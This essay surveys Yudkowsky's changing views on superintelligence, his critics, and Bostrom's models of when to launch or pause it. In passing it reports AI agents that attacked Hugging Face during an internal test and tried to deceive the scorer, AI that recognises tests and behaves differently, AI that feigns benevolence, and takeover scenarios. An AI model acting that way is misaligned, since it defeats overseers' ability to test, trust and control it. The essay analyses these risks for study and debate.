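By 1997 he had an argument that was supposed to prove that building a superintelligence was right. He reconstructed it eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008):

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, every outcome has a value of zero, so this possibility makes no difference to any calculation of expected value.
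3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could solve it, so people should build one.

He also answered the objection that a superintelligence might exterminate humanity. He argued that either extermination would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case building the superintelligence couldn't be wrong.

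The argument leaves out the possibility that human lives matter but a superintelligence has no reason to care about them. Suppose building one is worth +10 if it discovers what is right and does it, 0 if nothing matters, and −1,000 in the omitted case. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected value is 6 + 0 − 100, or −94. Without the third case, the result can never be negative. Yudkowsky's own diagnosis is similar, that he had assumed without noticing that an argument capable of compelling any mind was the same thing as what people mean by "right".

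*The Singularitarian Principles* gives Yudkowsky's fullest early account of the benefits. The best outcome, which he called "Apotheosis", was endless growth in intelligence and strength of personality for every human being. It would also end old age, poverty, tyranny and abuse. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted all four of his grandparents to live to see the change. He recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. By the 2001 revision he considered this only "probably true", and he didn't know whether such a mind's ethics would look like kindness and love.

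Yudkowsky still thought that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He believed that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. The superweapon he feared most was nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a very short global war. He opposed banning even nanotechnology, because a ban in the democracies would leave it to rogue states and terrorists, and public fear of one technology would spread to the rest. He argued that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war.

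Much of this depends on assuming that delay would gain nothing. If people faced the same choice in 50 years with the same odds, waiting would only mean more deaths from old age. But if they could use the time to improve their odds, those deaths would have to be weighed against a better chance of survival for everyone else.

### Friendly AI as a backup plan

Yudkowsky first worked on making AI safe to repair what he saw as a small flaw in his plan. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he noticed in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who had funded the start of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky didn't want to accept Atkins's help for a project that Atkins might have reason to regret. People with this preference would also have a motive to support a rival project that respected it.

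He therefore started to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case it couldn't discover one by pure reasoning. He didn't yet think he had been wrong about anything important. But he now had to ask how a programmer could put any values into a machine, a problem he had previously left to the machine.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He argued that the design couldn't rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. He now described both the potential benefits and the potential harms as arbitrarily large.

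Yudkowsky didn't expect the kind of revolt found in fiction. He traced stories about enslaved and rebellious machines to the social instincts of the people who wrote them, and one section of the book is titled "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity".

The book also considers an AI that turns the whole solar system into computers to carry out a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears this story can tell the AI has behaved badly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not have to choose between power and safety. But an AI could understand these judgements perfectly and still not act on them, so its designers would also have to make it care about them.

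Yudkowsky's strategy changed less than his theory. The book describes both regulation and relinquishment (voluntarily giving up a technology) as harmful policies. He had already abandoned a 1999 idea for an open-source "Manhattan Project" in which people would try every approach to AI at once, but he still planned to start writing code as soon as the Singularity Institute had enough money.

### The argument that changed his mind

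Yudkowsky credits his change of mind to the idea of an optimisation process, which he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight. He found a third case to compare when he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and so forced whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. All three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities, though natural selection and the physical effect involve no thoughts or desires.

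Until then he had imagined an AI's goals much as he imagined a person's. A person with a foolish goal might reconsider it, or realise that it wasn't what their teachers had meant. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a kind of engine with two main components:

- a model of the world, which predicts what would happen after each possible action
- a utility function, which gives each predicted outcome a score

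The AI takes whichever action leads to the highest score. A better model makes it more effective, but nothing in the model changes the scores. Bostrom later called this separation of intelligence from goals the orthogonality thesis.

When Yudkowsky applied this to his 1997 design, he concluded that the resulting AI would definitely have wiped out humanity, to the extent that the design made sense at all. The AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He had expected a superintelligence to discover a worthwhile purpose, but his design gave it a reason only to collect the means of pursuing one.

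The argument refutes his earlier belief that any superintelligence would be moral, but it doesn't show that most of the AI systems people might build would be dangerous. It also applies more easily to a machine with a separate, explicit utility function than to today's neural networks, whose goals, if any, emerge from training. That might reduce the danger if training on human writing gives a network some human values, but it might also increase it, because developers can't write the values they want directly into the network.

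His attitude to risk changed too. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had never really believed the Singularity could fail, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt may not really believe in fatal accidents. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but now saw that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't make the danger any smaller. He also saw that even the best competing project could kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on how good the competitors are. He decided to stop and say that he wasn't ready to write code.

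Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited for the solution was unlikely to finish first. He also thought that researchers without a concrete AI design would miss important problems. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg's forecast has held up so far, since companies have built very capable AI without any agreed method of making a superintelligence safe. But even if careless projects are likely to finish first, that is a reason to compete with them only if doing so would make the outcome better.

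Yudkowsky dates his realisation to late 2002, but *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to these essays by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts it in 2003. He wrote the essays about six years afterwards, and he admits that he is unsure of the order of events and cannot bear to reread his old work. The exact date is doubtful, but his publications from 2000, 2001 and 2004 show the same change of direction. In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recommended saying "Oops" after a mistake instead of looking for some way you were a little right.

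### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a superintelligence would pursue whatever goal it had, someone had to choose that goal. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky explains his idea of "volition" with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. In one of Yudkowsky's harder cases, Fred wants to kill someone out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, so his volition might not include the killing.

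The AI would make a similar extrapolation for everyone and look for wishes that agree. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of when to be careful:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wishes are.
- **Muddle** is how far they contradict themselves.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now.

Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as on numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would also take much less agreement than making it happen. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

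Yudkowsky made the proposal partly to avoid giving programmers too much power. He thought they had no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and even the wisest people might be wrong about morality. He also rejected short lists of moral rules. If human psychology has hundreds of drives and the programmers write down ten, an AI might satisfy those ten perfectly and ignore everything else. For example, it could protect people from every injury by taking away their freedom.

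Yudkowsky intended the extrapolation as a starting point rather than a permanent government. The AI would first determine what sort of program humanity wanted, then rewrite or replace itself to match. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, or if people didn't want the system, it was supposed to shut down safely. He changed his mind about some of the details within two days of writing the essay, and added a note to the text that it was already obsolete.

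The hardest philosophical problem is that people's wishes might not converge. Two thoughtful people who knew all the relevant facts could still disagree about religion or how to treat animals. The programmers would also have to define what it means to think faster or become a better person, and different definitions might give different answers. The AI might also overrule people because it predicted that wiser versions of them would approve. Yudkowsky thought nobody should treat a friend this way if the friend had heard the argument and still disagreed. But he saw little moral difference between killing someone with a bullet and giving him a genie that would obey a fatal wish. An AI that refused such a wish would be disobeying its master for his own good, so even a successful design might permit something close to a rebellion.

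Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for a Friendly AI was easier than specifying one that would stay fixed while the AI rewrote itself and wouldn't accidentally lead to human extinction. Moore's law made the problem more urgent, because cheaper computing let careless people build powerful AI by trial and error but didn't help anyone make it friendly.

### The smiling faces

One of his examples of such an accident is an AI that learns to make humans smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky aimed the example partly at the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested that AI could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's reply that he meant a system better at this than any human, which would certainly not confuse a microscopic drawing with a happy person.

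Yudkowsky answered with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to find hidden tanks in photographs. The network sorted the photographs correctly, but the ones with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, an AI trained on pictures of smiling people might learn a goal that fits all the pictures but can also be satisfied by things other than smiles.

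Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know the difference between a person and a drawing. But that knowledge would solve the problem only if the AI's goal was to make people happy. If early training had given it a goal that the drawings also satisfied, knowing the difference would not give it a reason to change that goal. Modern language models are much better than the army's network at telling what people mean, so the original example looks dated. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it.

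### A future worth having

In posts from around the time of his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also described the kind of superintelligence he would like. He is strongly individualistic, and some of his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than him and acted on his behalf. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that gave the world better rules, faded into the background like a law of nature, and disappeared once nobody needed it. He added that this was only his own human opinion, and that he had no right to program it directly into an AI.

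Yudkowsky used the name "Fun Theory" for the study of what would make life in such a world worth living. The obvious worry is boredom, since someone who lived for a million years and could have anything they wanted might run out of things to do. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he accepted that a smarter mind gets bored with a given problem sooner. Someone who has solved an ordinary Rubik's cube might find a four-dimensional version completely new, while a smarter mind might see it as more of the same. But smarter minds also find new kinds of problem. Judging from the step between apes and humans, he thought the number of enjoyable things to do grows exponentially as intelligence increases steadily.

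Even if its growth were exponential, a mind could not stop growing without eventually getting bored. Suppose it has 1,000 interesting problems and solves 100 a year, so it will run out in ten years. If the next step in intelligence doubles both numbers, it will have 2,000 problems, solve 200 a year, and again run out in ten years. This need to keep growing brings back Vinge's worry that an immortal might eventually have little in common with the person it once was.

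Yudkowsky's later views on fun also allowed for ordinary human faults. In 2000 he thought people should always be ready to have their thoughts broadcast to the world. By 2008 he accepted that people might reasonably keep secrets and go on competing with one another. He wanted a future in which people still faced challenges, not one in which a machine had solved every problem for them.

### From Friendly AI to a ban

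Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" still treats superintelligence as a possible solution to other dangers, such as nanotechnology. It distinguishes two ways to fail. A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, so that the project would do harm even if it worked as planned. A technical failure means the machine doesn't do what its designers intended. An AI that took away people's freedom because its designers valued only safety would be a philosophical failure, and the smiling faces would be a technical one.

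By June 2022, when he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky had almost given up hope of avoiding technical failure. He argued that researchers would have to get an AI's goals right the first time one was powerful enough to kill everyone. They could experiment on weaker systems, but he expected many methods that worked on those to fail on more capable ones. He also argued that training an AI to behave in a certain way doesn't ensure that it will want what the training rewarded. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, but people who inherited their desires invented contraception.

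Yudkowsky's standards for success had become very low. He wrote that he would accept an AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it performed some decisive feat of engineering, meaning one that would stop other projects from destroying the world. He considered the situation desperate and did not claim that such a risk would normally be acceptable.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to track sales of advanced chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In an interview after the release of GPT-4, he said the world would more likely than not survive GPT-5. He also warned that a fixed limit on computing power would only slow progress, because better algorithms would get more out of the same chips.

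Yudkowsky's call for a ban was close to the opposite of his position in 2000, when he argued that a ban would hand dangerous technology to rogue states. He reversed himself partly because he had changed his mind about what superintelligence would do. A state that secretly builds a weapon may gain an advantage over states that obey a ban, but nobody gains by building a superintelligence first if it would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to keep the agreement, but one that expected to control the machine would still have a reason to cheat, so Yudkowsky wanted the ban backed by force.

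*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote for a general audience with MIRI president Nate Soares, argues that developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't reliably choose what those systems will want. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with even slightly strange preferences would probably prefer to use the world's resources for something other than keeping humans alive.

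### Does his case need an intelligence explosion?

In 2008 Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on the intelligence explosion, and in 2013 he analysed the possible growth curves in detail. The newer argument doesn't depend on it. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in MIRI's online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a very rapid takeoff through recursive self-improvement fairly likely, but they argue only that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans. On this view, the speed of the change makes little difference to the outcome, though it affects how soon people need to act.

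They also describe how AI could advance suddenly without improving itself. As a precedent, they cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had also used against Hanson. They think our ancestors crossed a threshold as their brains gradually grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that AI might cross a similar one when developers make a model larger or give it a better long-term memory.

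The comparison of sizes is weaker than it may seem. According to the supplement, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, far more than the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and it didn't produce a superintelligence. A threshold could still exist further on, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where one might be.

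Some critics still thought the book depended on an intelligence explosion and complained that it barely mentioned one, let alone defended it. Defenders pointed to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable overpowers humanity. Sable considers making itself more intelligent but at first decides against it, because it doesn't yet know how to make sure an improved version would share its goals. This resembles the argument Mennen made in 2017.

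The defenders are right about the structure of the argument, so Yudkowsky now rejects the claim that a takeover requires an intelligence explosion. But if he means that speed hardly affects the danger, he goes too far, unless the lessons people learned from weaker systems during a slower transition would be useless later. Many of his critics think those lessons would be useful.

### What his critics dispute

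In October 2010 Goertzel, who had once called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years, published an essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness would very probably end the human race. Goertzel could find no rigorous argument for it, so he put one together himself:

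1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
2. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. An AI that reached a certain level might improve itself too quickly for people to stop it.
4. If that happened to an AI without provably friendly goals, it would probably have no respect for human life.

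Goertzel accepted the first step but thought it irrelevant, because people would design an AI, teach it and live alongside it, much as they raise children, rather than pick a mind at random. He also doubted that a rough version of human values would be so fragile. He expected researchers to learn more about AI ethics by experimenting with early systems than from theory alone.

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky replies to the comparison with children by arguing that moral teaching works on a child because the child already has human emotions, which supply everything the teacher leaves out. The same lesson might have a very different effect on a mind without those emotions. But this doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing would be as alien as a random mind. It would have far more information about human values than any list of commandments could provide, though it might learn to imitate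 those values without sharing them.

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection in a review of the 2025 book. Yudkowsky and Soares often use evolution to show how training can produce the wrong desires. But evolution was not a deliberate effort to make humans care about how many descendants they had in an unfamiliar environment, whereas AI developers can deliberately test a system in new situations and correct what they find. Yudkowsky can reply that an AI might recognise a test, and that developers might train away the signs of a bad goal without removing the goal. The evolutionary comparison therefore shows how training could go wrong, but it is little help in estimating how often it would.

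Christiano published a list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky soon after "AGI Ruin". He agreed that there was a good chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity, but thought Yudkowsky was much too confident about how it would happen. One of his main complaints was that Yudkowsky moved too easily between two claims:

- People have to get alignment right on the first critical try.
- People can't learn much about alignment before that try.

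The first claim is almost true by definition, since a failure on that try would leave no one to try again. The second claim would need separate evidence. Aircraft engineers, for instance, test models in wind tunnels before anyone boards the full-sized plane, so a safe first passenger flight doesn't have to depend on luck.

Yudkowsky's best answer is the point he and his colleagues made in 2010, that an AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. An aircraft can't deceive its testers this way in a wind tunnel. Christiano didn't think "smart enough to improve itself" was a single crucial threshold. He replies that AI systems will get better at research gradually, so people could use earlier ones to study alignment and to watch later ones. Using earlier systems this way would help only if people could trust them, or at least check their work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in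 2026 support both sides to some extent. They gave researchers a great deal to learn from, as Christiano would expect, but some were also trying to deceive the scorer.

### Does he still want superintelligence?

Yudkowsky hasn't ruled out superintelligence forever. In *Time* he wrote that humans could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights. It would probably also require AI that its makers could understand, unlike today's enormous arrays of numbers. In "AGI Ruin" he guessed that people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that really work. He therefore thinks the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, which people could gain with time.

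He doubts that people as they are now would remove it soon enough, and has said in interviews since 2023 that humanity should use a halt in AI development to enhance human intelligence. People much smarter than today's best researchers might be able to solve alignment and to notice when they hadn't. They would also start with human emotions and values, which nobody yet knows how to give to a machine. But they might use their abilities to gain power over everyone else, so Vinge's warning that enhanced people could become a "sinister elite" applies to this plan.

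Yudkowsky's interest in enhancing human intelligence goes back to his 1996 guide to the subject. In a December 2002 message, which a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes, he said he would like organisations to pursue it. He offered to share his ideas if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and there were a way around the legal problems with the US drug regulator. He worked on AI because too few people cared about enhancement to pay for it, and because computers were getting faster. An international halt would remove the second reason.

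Such a halt might have to be long. If enhancement worked by selecting embryos or editing their genes, the children would need about 20 years to grow up and perhaps longer to solve the problem. By Yudkowsky's old figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 1.1 billion people would die in those 20 years, or 13% of the number now alive. If a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and only people now alive count, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 13 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain under present conditions, so he can accept the delay without valuing those lives any less than he did in 2000. By the same calculation, someone who put the risk at 5% would want to go ahead.

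## Should superintelligence be hurried, delayed or given up?

If a safe superintelligence would do a great deal of good, delaying it postpones the benefits, and people die while they wait, but delay may also lower the chance of a catastrophe. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives count. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live could accept a delay of millions of years for a small gain in safety, while someone who counts only people alive today might not want to wait even one year.

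### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what delay costs people who do not exist yet. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support happy lives, but at present nearly all of that energy goes to waste. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it contains 10^13 stars and each could support 10^10 biological humans, then

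10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 people

could live there at once. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay would cost 10^23 lives, which is more than ten trillion a second. The number is far larger if people could live as computer simulations. Bostrom assumed that a star could power 10^42 operations a second and that a brain needs 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds. The loss is then about 10^29 lives a second.

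Bostrom argued that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being and care as much about possible people as about actual ones, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Settling space even one second sooner would apparently do more good than any charity, which seems an overwhelming argument for haste. But a delay would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

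Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year would be equally good. One percent of that future is 10 million years, so raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth about that much delay. Bostrom could write "over" 10 million years because galaxies last for several billion years.

But a total utilitarian shouldn't necessarily wait 10 million years, because humanity could go extinct in some other way in the meantime, for example through a war or an engineered pandemic. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of launching superintelligence. In such a model, people should wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a good launch from another year of safety work is greater than the chance that something else destroys them that year.

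For example, suppose that the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, to 18%, then 16.2%, and so on. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch comes after about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. If that other risk is 0.5% a year, the best time comes after 14 years, when the risk from AI is still 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish people would accept an even higher one.

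### Counting only people alive today

On a "person-affecting" view, never being born harms nobody, so extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Bostrom also considered this view in 2003. He wrote that if people alive now would die at the usual ages anyway, each would lose about 40 years to extinction, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But if they had even a small chance of living long enough to share in the wealth from space, they would have a strong interest in reaching it quickly as well as safely.

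Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops this into a series of models. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die without it. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette, because people who decline to play are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

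His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This would give them about 1,400 more years (1 divided by 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

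(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is acceptable. The limit drops sharply if the medical benefits are smaller. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it is 33% if success would add only 20 years of life, or 67% if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

In a podcast interview released on 19 November 2026, Bostrom called his lifespan estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years "maybe" a conservative lower bound. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

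The 97% limit applies only if the alternative is never to launch superintelligence. Someone who faced a 50% risk today and could reduce it to 10% in five years should usually wait, even though both risks are far below the limit.

### How much safety must a year buy?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population of about 8.3 billion. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end these deaths, that launching a superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that the aim is to save as many people now alive as possible.

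Launching today saves 80% of them on average. If people wait a year, 0.75% die first, so the two choices are equally good when

0.9925 × (1 − p) = 0.80

where p is the risk at the later launch. This gives a p of 19.4%. A year of delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. The necessary cut depends on the starting risk:

| Risk of launching today | Cut needed to justify a one-year delay |
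|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 points |
| 20% | 0.60 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points |
| 90% | 0.08 points |

The more dangerous superintelligence is, the less people lose by waiting, because a launch that would probably kill everyone wouldn't save many lives. This is why Yudkowsky can accept a halt of decades. The 13-point cut in risk given earlier for a 20-year halt applies if the halt removes the risk completely. If some risk remained at the end, a smaller cut would be enough.

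### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks how long people should wait if safety work lowers the risk by the same proportion every year. His formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

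If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under the formula is only about eight months. This seems to conflict with the break-even example, because the first year of safety work would cut the risk by two percentage points, more than three times the cut needed in that example. The results differ because Bostrom sets the death rate in the formula at a constant 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Real death rates start low and rise with age, so far fewer people die in the first years of a delay. At a death rate of 2.5%, a year's delay must cut the risk by about two points to break even, which is almost exactly what safety work would achieve.

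Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula instead gives much longer waits in several cases:

| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait with 0.75% dying each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 26 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
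| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column overstates the long waits, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. With a constant death rate of 1%, the 11 years become about nine. But that is still more than ten times Bostrom's eight months, so his case for a very short delay depends a good deal on a simplification.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

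The best delay also depends on people's preferences. In the case with the eight-month wait, it rises to 2.6 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before it. If they also expect life to be twice as good after a successful launch, the best choice is to launch at once. If, in addition, they value each extra year of life somewhat less the more years they have, the best delay becomes 1.1 years.

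### What the calculation leaves out

The break-even example is useful for seeing which numbers matter, but it omits several things:

- **Quality of life.** If superintelligence would also end poverty and chronic pain, a year's delay costs the living more than the deaths alone suggest.
- **Future people.** If they count equally, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh a year of ordinary deaths.
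- **Diminishing returns.** A risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year drops by two points in the first year but by only 0.8 in the tenth.
- **Other catastrophes.** A 0.1% yearly chance that something else kills everyone would raise the necessary cut from 0.60 points to 0.69.
- **Other medicine.** If ordinary research slowed ageing, waiting would cost fewer lives. Bostrom calculates that if people expected age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. He does not estimate how likely this is.

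It also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to the risk. People would also prefer different launch dates. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain from an earlier launch, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait for the risk to fall. If policy gave extra weight to the worst off, he thinks the best date would usually be earlier. Yet some of the worst off might refuse. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and a launch would impose a similar gamble on people who had turned it down.

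Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports that the writer Steven Levy, interviewing Bostrom for *Wired*, objected that ordinary deaths leave room for new generations but extinction does not. Bostrom, who calls himself a "fretful optimist", answered that he had been very concerned with that, but that in his paper he considers what would be best for people who already exist.

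Bostrom has not claimed that the timing of superintelligence should be judged only by its effects on people now alive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct. The paper's preface says he had also planned to analyse the timing for future people, but that this work "might never get done". His 2003 and 2026 conclusions are compatible, since he had already noted in 2003 that people who count only the living should care more about speed. Readers who want to know what to do, all things considered, would still have to decide how much weight to give each view.

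### When to pause

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Until someone builds a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can test it, look for ways it might fail, and use it to help with the research. He expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

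In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach this stage quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, he would speed up the earlier work to start the pause sooner.

People would also learn from tests during the pause. In one of his models, the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. A second pass lowers it to about 12%, even if nobody makes the system safer in between. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they do not, rather than fix a date in advance.

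Testing works only if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. In an interview reported in NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, Bostrom said that AI agents can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes decide to behave differently as a result. If a dangerous system passed as often as a safe one, people would learn nothing from two passes, and the average risk would still be 50%.

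The plan also depends on little going wrong before deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test, so a pause between testing and release would not have prevented the attack. With a more capable system, the company would need good containment before the pause began.

### The positions of 2025 and 2026

Accelerationists generally think that the risk is small or that delay would do little to reduce it, though successionists may also accept a future without humans. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects a year of safety work to cut it by a tenth would reduce it by only half a percentage point by waiting. On a person-affecting view, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, so that person should favour haste even while taking the danger seriously.

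The mathematician Olle Häggström puts the risk much higher. In *full speed ahead*, he criticises papers by Bostrom and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for what he sees as accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65. If he is right about the danger, he could oppose haste out of self-interest alone.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Because public support is a separate requirement, development would have to wait for it even if superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy.

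The following month, OpenAI took a position closer to Bostrom's. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, quotes the company as saying that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. OpenAI also raised the possibility of slowing development to study systems capable of recursive self-improvement, but its red line applied to deployment, not development.

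Amodei called for slower progress in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to NDTV, he had concluded that existing safeguards could not stop AI agents from forming swarms and going rogue. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on pace, and international cooperation. His proposal makes sense if the risk is substantial and a modest slowdown would lower it, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks present methods will never produce a safe superintelligence.

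On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was "arriving". Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Wang thought AI research was much less demanding than proving the hypothesis, so he expected AI to automate that research.

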